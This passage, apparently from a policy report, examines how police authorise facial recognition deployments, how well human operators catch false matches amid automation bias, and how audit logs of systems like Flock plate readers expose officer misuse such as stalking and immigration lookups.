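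An independent office can also fail for lack of people. In *Home Office Consultation*, Webster says a large backlog built up in his own office while the post of Biometrics Commissioner was vacant, because the law allows only the Commissioner to consider certain police applications to keep people's biometric data. He wants the law to let others act for the new regulator. An office that authorised live deployments would need deputies even more, because a wanted person may be gone by the next day.

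### When approval becomes routine signing

An authorisation becomes a formality when requests are frequent and similar, and refusing one takes more effort than approving it. A superintendent who approves sending the same van to the same station every Saturday will probably read the twentieth application less carefully than the first. The inspector who applies may also start copying the reasons from last week's form.

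Fixed cameras make the problem worse. A van leaves when its authorised hours end, so the next deployment requires a new decision. The cameras in a pilot in Croydon, south London, stayed in place from October 2025 to March 2026, and the Home Office credits them with 173 arrests. When cameras are already installed and leading to arrests, renewing their authorisation can easily seem like paperwork. The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of vans available to forces, so each superintendent will receive more requests unless more superintendents handle them.

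Moving the decision to a judge does not remove this risk, since a judge with 40 similar requests and no opposing lawyer may also approve them quickly. As with adoption decisions, changes to requests are better evidence of careful review than the number of refusals. A force can count how often the authorising officer shortens a watchlist or reduces the deployment hours, and check whether the written reasons differ between operations.

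Forces can also make each request less routine. The application could state how many people on the watchlist the last deployment at the same place found, how many false alerts it gave and how many people officers stopped without result. If five Saturday deployments at the station have found none of the robbers, the inspector should have to explain why a sixth would be different. Each authorisation should expire after a short period, with no automatic renewal. For low-risk searches it may be better to drop the senior signature, because a superintendent who doesn't have to sign hundreds of them has more time to review requests like the one for the station.

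### What the Home Office consultation asked

The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework between 4 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. It proposed that trained staff could use these technologies without further approval in some circumstances, while other uses would need approval from a more senior officer or an independent body. The level of approval would depend on the seriousness of the harm, the place, the source of the data, the number of faces and the urgency. The Home Office also asked whether police should ever need permission from an independent body, and who should approve searches of other government databases.

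Public attitudes give some support to a sliding scale. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, 89 per cent accepted live facial recognition for murder cases, but only 56 per cent accepted it for antisocial behaviour. When asked about the technology in general, 24 per cent said live use against crime was always acceptable, and 36 per cent said the same of retrospective use. But these questions covered only whether the uses were acceptable, so the answers don't show whether people would trust a superintendent to decide.

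Researchers from PROBabLE Futures, a project on AI in criminal justice, proposed stronger outside control in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026). They would set low, medium and high risk categories based on what police do rather than on the technology. High-risk activities would need advance authorisation from an independent regulator and already certified equipment. Carrying out a regulated activity outside the rules would be an offence. Their model is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which already makes certain kinds of surveillance illegal unless the agency follows the Act.

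This approach would cover methods that a law about faces would miss. For example, software can search hundreds of hours of street footage for a man in a distinctive jacket and trace his route without comparing his face. O'Sullivan reports that Police Scotland wants to test such a tool in Aberdeen, without its facial recognition function. A rule based on activity would require similar authorisation whether police followed someone by his jacket or by his face, if the intrusion was similar.

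Webster also called for an independent regulator to authorise high-risk activities in advance. His response shares much of its wording with the researchers', so the two submissions aren't independent evidence for the idea. He says the regulator should judge types of technology rather than individual systems. Codes of practice would set the levels of authorisation and specify the exceptional cases that need the regulator's agreement.

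On that reading, the regulator might approve live facial recognition vans as a type and let a superintendent authorise most Saturday deployments. The 43 forces would then not each have to judge the same technology, but the regulator's approval would not establish whether the intelligence about the station was good enough. "Pre-authorisation by an independent regulator" can therefore describe two different controls, and a law would have to specify which one applies.

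In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), a lecturer in law at Brunel University of London, proposed keeping internal police authorisation and adding independent authorisation for specified deployments. He also proposed tiers for searches of other databases. This approach would let an independent body spend its limited time where it is most useful, although police and campaigners would no doubt disagree about which deployments to specify.

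Campaign groups disagreed about whether to copy the EU's AI Act. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) favoured a model inspired by the Act, with independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argued for prohibiting most uses of facial recognition and warned that the Act's safeguards were vague and easy to get around. The exception for first identifying a suspect partly supports that warning. But Article 5 shows that a law can require a judge to authorise live identification without banning it outright, so the weak rule on later searches is a reason to copy the Act selectively.

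### The government's response

The government had planned to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation's close, but took almost nine months. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promised a statutory framework with specific powers and duties for law enforcement and other public bodies. A new oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators.

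The accompanying announcement said that the law would require facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, and that a statutory code would set detailed rules. In extreme cases, the oversight body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. That power could be valuable against a force that kept breaking the rules, but it would not require anyone independent to approve the inspector's application before the camera is used on Saturday. The announcement did not say who would authorise each use.

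According to the announcement, police will use facial recognition only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". This new test sounds looser than the College's existing one, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect that someone on the watchlist will attend. The wording also leaves out missing people and registered sex offenders who have broken no rule, although police now use the technology to find both. A press announcement is not a legal text, so the bill may settle these points differently.

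Webster welcomed the plan but said it left open how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether individual applications of the technology were acceptable, and which safeguards would be in the act rather than the code. The last of these matters for authorisation because ministers and regulators can usually change a code more easily than Parliament can change an act. If the rank of superintendent or the need for independent approval is set only in the code, a later government could weaken that requirement with less debate.

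The rules are to be part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation of technology in policing, which gives MPs a chance to ask about authorisation. Until a new law takes effect, the College's guidance remains the main procedure for live deployments in England and Wales.

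The planned legislation would not govern Police Scotland, which wants to use live facial recognition. The Scottish Government calls that use an operational matter for the force, within existing human rights and data protection law and a statutory code on biometrics. Webster told O'Sullivan that, without its own act, Scotland would leave the police to decide what counts as necessary and proportionate. He expected the Scottish Police Authority, the force's civilian oversight body, to do its own rights review of the technology first. That review might delay or change adoption, but a senior officer could still make each later decision under the force's own criteria.

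## How operators check an output, and how often the check works

The superintendent who authorises a deployment will not see its alerts. Once the camera or search is running, an operator has to decide whether the face on the screen belongs to the person the software has picked out. Comparing the faces of two strangers is much harder than recognising a friend, which most people can do easily even from a poor photograph. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) puts the average person's error rate at 10 to 30 per cent in standard tests with unfamiliar faces.

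### The parts of a check

With a high match threshold, the operator has fewer strangers to reject, but they look much more like the wanted person. An article in Policing Insight notes that suppliers or agencies often set thresholds quietly, so the operator may not know how high the threshold is.

The display also affects the operator's decision. A retrospective search often returns a list of candidates with a score beside each one. Long lists make the operator's work harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which Australian government face examiners compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. The longer lists led to more false matches and fewer correct ones.

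A second examiner can catch the first one's mistakes if she compares the faces before learning the first one's decision. If both are wrong, requiring police to find other evidence before an arrest can still protect the innocent person. Phone records and work rotas do not depend on what anyone looks like, so they are unlikely to implicate the same wrong person.

These checks help only if the operator can reject an output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An exhausted operator fails the third condition, even if she is free to reject a match.

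### The EU rule on verification by two people

Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective facial recognition. A police force or other deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Two officers who glance at the same screen and agree aloud probably have not verified the match separately. According to the Act's preamble, one of the verifiers can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record both decisions.

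The requirement for verification by two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff. But the Act doesn't define "disproportionate", and because police are among the main users of these systems, a broad national exemption could remove most of the rule's practical effect.

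There is a good argument for an exemption when a camera flags a suspected bomber in a crowded station, since he may disappear while a second examiner finishes another case. The argument is much weaker for a search after a burglary, where an hour's delay usually does little harm. National lawmakers could limit the exemption to urgent live alerts, and they have time to do so because the rule has been postponed until December 2027.

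### What Detroit agreed to do

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Argueta and colleagues report that the search that led to the arrest covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and that an examiner chose the ninth. A woman who had seen the thief only in security footage then picked Williams out of a photo lineup.

Williams sued, and the two sides settled in June 2024. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) sets out the rules that now apply to a search:

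1. An investigator who has completed the training submits a still image. The crime must be a homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion.
2. An examiner describes the quality of the image. She must refuse the search if the image is unsuitable or if there is no reasonable suspicion that the person in it took part in the crime.
3. If she finds a likely match, another examiner and a supervisor must agree, and all three sign the lead.
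4. The report to the investigator warns that the lead is not a positive identification. It includes the original image and any edited version, and says when the police took the candidate's photograph and how many other pictures of that person the database holds.
5. The investigator looks for independent, reliable evidence. A lead and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest.
6. Two commanding officers approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

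The number of other pictures of the man in the database is useful to know. If there are five more and the software ranked none of them highly, his resemblance to the thief in one old picture is weak evidence.

The settlement also restricts lineups. A supervisor must first confirm that independent evidence links the suspect to the crime, and only someone who saw the offender in person may view the lineup. The officer who presents the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect. Detroit also bans using the image that the search returned, although another photograph of the same person will show the same face.

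An experiment by Argueta and colleagues shows why a lineup is poor confirmation of a face search. The researchers had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs, then showed them six pictures one at a time after a short break. In most of the lineups, the researchers had replaced the man with the most similar innocent face an algorithm could find. Students picked the lookalike in 8 per cent of lineups when the algorithm had searched 500 images, 9 per cent when it had searched 5,000 and 20 per cent when it had searched 24,000.

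The students had studied the face for several minutes, which few witnesses of a robbery can do, and some of the target faces differed between the two phases of the experiment. But the explanation is plausible, because a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, and police databases are far larger than 24,000 images. A witness who remembers the robber's face can make the same mistake as the software, so the identification partly repeats the search and is not fully independent evidence. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 also requires police to have other evidence before they hold a lineup with a suspect identified by facial recognition.

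Additional sign-offs are less valuable. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes the Detroit police as saying that after the Williams arrest they wrote a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. Yet in 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search led to her and the victim picked her out of a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim's description of the offender had not mentioned a pregnancy. An investigator who had to compare the lead with other evidence would have had an obvious reason to stop.

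The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the police may not weaken its protections before then. The police also agreed to audit past arrests that followed a face search and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. These rules bind only Detroit, but other police forces could adopt them voluntarily.

### The arithmetic of alerts

The value of an operator's check depends on both her skill and how many wanted people pass the camera. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90 per cent of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, it produces 18 true alerts and about 10 false ones. About 64 per cent of the alerts are therefore correct before anyone checks them.

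| Who checks the alerts | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| An operator who rejects 80% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | About 16 | 2 | 89% |
| An operator who rejects 30% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | About 16 | 7 | 70% |

The less successful operator may be just as careful. The software flags people who resemble someone on the watchlist, and she often sees the same resemblance. Of the ten innocent people in this example, she would send officers to stop seven.

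If only two wanted people pass the camera, the system produces about two true alerts but still ten false ones. Even the better operator is then right about only 45 per cent of the alerts they accept. The intelligence that the authorising officer accepts before the deployment can therefore matter as much as the operator's skill at checking alerts.

*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* (Wilding and Booth) reports that Thames Valley Police's live cameras scanned around 100,000 faces in their first months of use, about as many as in this example, and that police made six arrests. These figures do not show how well the operators did, because they leave out the number of alerts, rejections and mistaken stops.

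### How many false matches people catch

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how many false matches people catch. The researchers gave 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. Nine pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person. The researchers did not tell the volunteers the algorithm's answer.

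The volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest threshold setting, where the algorithm wrongly matched between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They accepted 21 per cent at the strictest setting, where it wrongly matched between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but they are harder for a person to catch. A loose threshold isn't safer, because it gives the operator many more false matches to reject.

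The volunteers also failed to confirm a third of the true matches. If the operator in the example performed as they did at the strictest setting, she would let through about two of the ten false alerts and dismiss six of the 18 wanted people. Of the alerts she accepted, 85 per cent would be correct, but any of the six people she dismissed could be dangerous.

Live facial recognition probably produces harder cases than this experiment did. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software compares each passer-by with all 10,000. To flag only 1 in 10,000 passers-by wrongly, it can make only about one false match in 100 million comparisons, so the strangers it flags should look very much like someone on the list. The volunteers also had clear, well-lit photographs. However, a trained operator might do better, and the large share of false pairs may have made the volunteers unusually ready to answer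 "different".

### How the software's answer sways people

An operator normally knows that the software has suggested a match, which can lead to automation bias. Experiments on this mostly use members of the public and simulated systems. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) concludes that humans currently seem to be the weaker part of a human–AI team in face matching, because algorithms alone do better than most people, even when those people have an algorithm's help.

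Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how a simulated face-matching system both helped and harmed its users' judgements. Each of the 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces, shown for two, five or ten seconds. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

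Participants were right in 65 per cent of cases alone and 79 per cent with the system's help. They would have reached 92 per cent by always agreeing with it. On pairs the system got wrong, its answers reduced their accuracy by 31 per cent from the starting level when they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45 per cent when they had seen them for two or five. Each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the difference between viewing times could be due to chance.

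The least certain participants were misled most often. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for those who had been definite. This is a problem for the police because a blurred image makes an operator less certain and can also make the software less accurate.

The 92 per cent figure does not by itself justify leaving the decision to the software. Half the pairs in the experiment were true matches, while a police search may return only strangers. Overall accuracy also gives missed and false matches equal weight, although only a false match can lead police to detain an innocent person. The result does show that a force cannot assume its operators will correct the software's mistakes.

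Other information on the screen can mislead operators more than a confidence score does. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare an offender's face with three candidates. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a 7-point scale of similarity to the offender, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.2 and the face with the lowest score 3.2. But they were no more likely to choose the face with the highest score as the offender.

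In another task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time of the offence and one as having served in the coast guard. Among participants who chose anyone, 51 per cent chose the man with similar past crimes, about twice the share who chose each of the others. In the task with scores, 74 per cent of participants chose someone, and 57 per cent did so in the task with descriptions, although all the candidates were presumably innocent.

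It is too early to conclude that scores are harmless, because the task with scores used white faces and the other task used Black faces, most participants were white, and many had paid little attention to the details. Even so, a police force can easily hide a criminal record until the operator has compared the faces, and the record is not evidence of whether two photographs show the same man.

Earlier experiments reached similar conclusions. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) summarises work by Fysh and Bindemann, in which people did better when an algorithm's label was right and worse when it was wrong. According to Hua and colleagues, participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them. The experiment is now mainly of historical value because its made-up algorithm was right only 60 per cent of the time, but the direction of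 the effect has not changed as systems have improved.

It is less certain whether police officers react the same way. The College of Policing says there is little experimental evidence on automation bias in law enforcement, in contrast to aviation and healthcare.

### Evidence from police work

The best-known field study, published in 2019, is now mainly of historical interest. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six live facial recognition trials by the Metropolitan Police and analysed 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 as not credible and sent officers after the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 and found that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

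If all 16 rejections were correct, the operators caught 16 of 30 false matches, or slightly over half. That rate would fall between those of the two operators in the table above. But nobody checked the identities of the people in the rejected matches, and the numbers are small. Fussey and Murray also described a presumption to intervene, with officers sometimes setting off to stop a person before the operators had finished discussing the match.

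The technology has improved since then. In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among roughly 2,000, from more than three million faces scanned. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, a thirtieth of the rate in the worked example. This is the force's own count, and it doesn't measure how well operators recognise errors. It does suggest that most operators now see very few errors, which may make them less likely to notice the next one.

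Risk scores are even harder to check than face matches, because the person checking has no second photograph to compare with the prediction. Spain's VioGén software uses an officer's answers to a questionnaire to estimate the risk that someone will attack a current or former partner again. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, reported in a 2022 audit that officers kept the software's score in about 95 per cent of cases. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so the check was meant to catch women whose risk the software had underestimated.

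Officers should accept a score that is right, so a 95 per cent acceptance rate does not prove automation bias. To test for bias, an auditor would have to look at cases where the officer had information that the questionnaire missed, and count how often she raised the score. The figure describes the older version of VioGén, which Spain revised in 2025. Unlike a false face match, which harms the person misidentified, a score that is too low may leave a woman without protection if the officer accepts it.

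The arrest of Alvi Choudhury, which Wilding and Booth reported in 2026, shows that a human check can fail even when the operator has plenty of time. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. Their search of the national database matched the suspect with Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton and said he had never visited the city. Officers handcuffed him at home and held him for almost ten hours.

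Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026), by his lawyer Iain Gould, lists other warning signs. Choudhury had no convictions, and his photograph was more than four years old and came from an earlier wrongful arrest. He also offered the officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they still took him into custody.

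The force apologised for his distress but denied the arrest was unlawful. It said investigating officers had made their own visual comparison after the software found the match. The case shows why a second look at the same two faces is a weak check. Choudhury says the officers who later came to interview him had seen from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. Detroit's rules would have required independent evidence before the arrest, which would have given the officers good reason to ask where he was on the day of the crime.

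A good check matters more for some groups than for others. Wilding and Booth cite research for the Home Office in which, at certain settings, the database algorithm produced false positives for 5.5 per cent of Black faces, 4.0 per cent of Asian faces and 0.04 per cent of white faces. At those settings, an Asian person in the database depends on the operator's judgement far more often than a white person does. In January 2026, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had held for 13 hours after a mistaken match.

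### Whether the human check excuses a flawed tool

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, examined 41 policies in his influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unfair, while front-line workers take the blame for the tool's errors.

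Green would keep people in these decisions but wants agencies to show, before adoption, that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives should then review that evidence. For a face search tool, the police force would have to test its operators with the software, not just state that a trained officer will review every match.

Recent British research supports part of his argument. Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues (2026) interviewed police officers, lawyers, officials and suppliers in England and Wales for *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*. Northumbria University, which published the report in June 2026, says they found that the human in the loop often exists in name only and provides false assurance. They also warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy. The danger grows when forces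 chain tools together.

Better software could fail to reduce harm if operators check it less carefully. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a year and operators catch 80, so 20 get through. A new version makes only 30 errors, but the operators have come to trust it and catch just nine, so 21 get through. These numbers are invented. The research supports the warning, but it doesn't show how large the effect is because the interviews did not measure how many errors anyone missed.

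The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this idea to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, the same loss of attention that can turn a superintendent's authorisation into a formality. They write about software agents, but an operator who accepts 200 correct alerts in a row is in a similar position.

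Green objects to adopting a bad tool on the grounds that an operator will check its output, but accepts that having an operator can help. In the newest experiment, even untrained people rejected about four in five false matches at the strictest setting. Without any check, officers would have acted on all of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sensibly suggests testing whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. A force should therefore decide whether a tool is acceptable using the error rate that remains after a realistic check. If operators catch half the false matches in tests, the chief constable should not approve the tool on the assumption that they will catch nearly all.

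### Ways to make the check stronger

Police forces can hide information that might sway the operator. Stewart and Kukucka recommend shuffling the list of candidates and leaving out their scores and criminal records. They cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners were given search results in random order. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was. The software can show its scores after the operator records a decision, as long as it also records any change to that decision.

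This kind of blind review suits retrospective searches better than live ones, because an alert from a live camera tells the operator that the software has found a match. Even when participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues gave their own answer before seeing the system's, many still abandoned correct answers. The force should therefore keep the first answer and treat a disagreement with the software as a reason to investigate further. It should also hide the first examiner's decision from the second, which Detroit's rules do not explicitly require.

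Giving operators cases with a known answer is a more direct way to find out whether they are checking. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had already died. If an operator accepts 20 out of 100 such faces, her true acceptance rate is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. That range is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to rank operators with similar results.

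Seeded cases may also keep operators alert, since operators can no longer assume that every match is genuine. The false faces have to be close lookalikes, or the results will overstate how well operators catch false matches. The system must remove the seeded cases before anyone can act on them. Supervisors can use the results alongside the error counts they collect over time.

Extra viewing time helped only a little in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. Across both of their answers, participants were right 70 per cent of the time when they saw the faces for two seconds and 74 per cent when they saw them for ten. A few more seconds cannot add detail to a blurred picture, but an operator may need much longer to examine individual features or look up the date of a photograph.

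Checking everything with equal care can also waste time. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of specialists to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check each answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* proposes sending people only the cases the system is uncertain about. This would be risky for police, because a close lookalike can get a high match score and would then escape review. It would be better for an operator to check every match, spend more time on the uncertain ones, and have a more experienced examiner check those too.

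Many police users of facial recognition have had no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government review that found only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used it had completed formal training. They also describe the benefits of training in face comparison as small and inconsistent, so a short course is unlikely to turn an average operator into a good one. Training may help investigators more. Detroit's course teaches them that a lead is not an identification, that poor images make errors more likely and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin.

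Edakoth and colleagues note that trained face examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, are better than others at comparing strangers' faces. But Argueta and colleagues describe an older experiment in which professional examiners identified the matching face in only about 70 per cent of cases when choosing from the eight most similar passport photographs in a database of more than a million. Experience does not guarantee skill, so forces should choose operators by testing them.

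Forces will probably not have enough specialists to put one in every camera van. A force could assign them to retrospective searches for serious crimes, where a few hours' delay usually matters less and a mistake can lead directly to an arrest. Several small forces could share a team, which would also make it easier to find a second examiner who does not know the investigator.

The choice of software also affects the check. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, the share of false matches that people accepted varied almost twofold between four algorithms with similar accuracy. A force that compares products only on the supplier's error rates could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its operators are least able to spot. Before signing a contract, the force should have its own operators review false matches from each product, using images as poor as those they will use at work.

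## Recording and auditing what operators do

An operator can compare two faces correctly but have no proper reason for running the search. Checking the output does not catch this misuse. Someone has to examine the search itself, which is only possible if the software keeps an audit log, an automatic record of who used the tool, when, on what data and for what stated reason.

The best evidence on audit logs comes from American license plate readers, especially those made by Flock Safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras since 2017 and that about 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the system. An officer can search for a plate without a warrant and see where the cameras recorded it, often far outside her own town.

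### What a log has to record

| Entry | Example from a plate search | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | An officer's personal login | Whether she was entitled to search, and on duty |
| Time | 2.14 a.m. on 9 March | Whether the search fits her shift |
| Query | A full plate, or "white van with roof rack" | Whether she keeps searching for the same vehicle |
| Data searched | The town's own cameras, or a national network | Whether the search was wider than necessary |
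| Case number | The number of a burglary file | Whether the vehicle has anything to do with that case |
| Stated reason | "Suspect's car seen near the scene" | Whether the case file supports the reason |
| Result | Three sightings, with times and places | What she learned, even after the force has deleted the plate readings |
| Action taken | A patrol sent to a car park | Whether the search served a police purpose |

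The software can record most of this without the officer's help. The action taken is usually in a dispatch record or case file, so the auditor needs the case number to find it.

The log should also include searches that the software refuses. Flock Safety told Californian police in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* (Colwell) that a search containing a blocked keyword would return no data. The campaign site Have I Been Flocked says in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock does not log such attempts. If so, an officer whose search for "immigration" was refused could try again with "investigation", and an auditor would see only the second attempt.

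A name in the log is reliable only if the force controls who can log in. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026), compiled by a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, includes an Indianapolis officer accused of using a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search while suspended. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a former sheriff's employee in Georgia who allegedly used his old department's system more than 60 times in the three weeks after he left. Forces can prevent much of this by giving everyone a personal login that requires a second proof of identity, and by linking access to staff records so that it ends the day someone leaves or is suspended.

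Access should also depend on the officer's role. A patrol officer needs to know whether the car in front of her is stolen, but seldom needs a record of its movements over the past month. A detective with an open case might need both.

Nobody whose searches are in the log should be able to edit it. The software can let users add entries but not change them. It can also attach to each entry a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code, so that if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. Someone could still recalculate all the codes to hide the change, but comparing the log with a copy held outside the force would reveal it.

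Forces need to delete plate readings quickly, to limit what a dishonest officer can look up, but keep the log for longer, because it is evidence of the officer's searches. Croft reports that Georgia investigators arrested a former drug task force officer in August 2026 over searches in 2024 and 2025. A force that kept its log for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then.

### The legal minimum

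Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires automated police systems to log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. For consultations, such as plate searches, and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received it. Police may use the logs only to verify that processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep data intact and secure, and for criminal proceedings. The article sets no retention period and does not require anyone to review the logs regularly.

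British law has similar logging rules. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that if an officer is suspected of looking up a neighbour, for example, the log should show what information was available to the officer at the time. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the duty to log a justification. The government argued that an officer misusing a database was unlikely to record an honest reason, and estimated that the change would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year. The argument about honesty is right if officers record only a reason, but it is weaker if they must also name a case, because an auditor can then check whether the vehicle is in the case file.

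The AI Act adds more specific rules for high-risk systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) requires the log to contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data, such as a face image, that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

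These items do not include a reason or a case number. The log also does not have to keep the image from a search that found nothing, so an operator could search for an ex-husband's face, get no match and leave no picture for an auditor to find. Number plates are not biometric data, so Article 12(3) does not cover plate readers.

Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a police force whose supplier stores the logs should secure access to them in the contract. The duty does not apply before December 2027.

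### Immigration searches

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported the first large discovery from Flock's logs. Local and state police had made more than 4,000 lookups for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). ICE had no contract with Flock. The lookups appeared in records that anonymous researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, under public records law. Danville's log included searches by departments across the country because a national search covers every participating network.

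Similar requests in Virginia and Washington state produced similar results. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras* cites journalists who found nearly 3,000 such searches of Virginia's network in 12 months, although the state's police departments had said they would not use their systems for immigration enforcement. University researchers found that at least eight Washington agencies had shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) adds that the Border Patrol had searched the networks of ten more police departments that had not explicitly given it access.

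Some of these searches were proper. A search on behalf of ICE may be lawful where the officer works but still break the policy of a town whose cameras it covers. The town can discover this only if its log includes searches by outside officers and the reasons they gave. The counts also leave out searches done to help ICE if the officer typed "investigation" as the reason.

The audit logs also showed that some of Flock's own public statements were inaccurate. Its chief executive acknowledged this in August 2025 in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025). After reviewing the logs, he confirmed that Flock had run limited pilots with two federal agencies that enforce customs and immigration law.

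### Officers who tracked people they knew

A Washington Post investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing license plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those former partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

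One was the police chief of Braselton, Georgia. He searched for the cars of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Bakely learned the extent of the searches from the website Have I Been Flocked, which collects logs that police have released. Investigators arrested the chief in November 2025 on charges including stalking, and he died before trial.

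Flock says such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Fifty officers would be one in 2,800 users, but that counts only those who were caught. The Institute for Justice's database has since grown to 279 incidents, though it includes camera errors as well as misuse.

Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it reviewed, and that most came to light after victims complained. Its updated case list is more mixed, crediting several cases each to internal audits, reporters and victims. In Pinellas County, Florida, for example, journalists noticed unusual patterns in audit data that the sheriff's office already had. Their discovery led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching for one woman 300 times.

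### Typed reasons and lists of reasons

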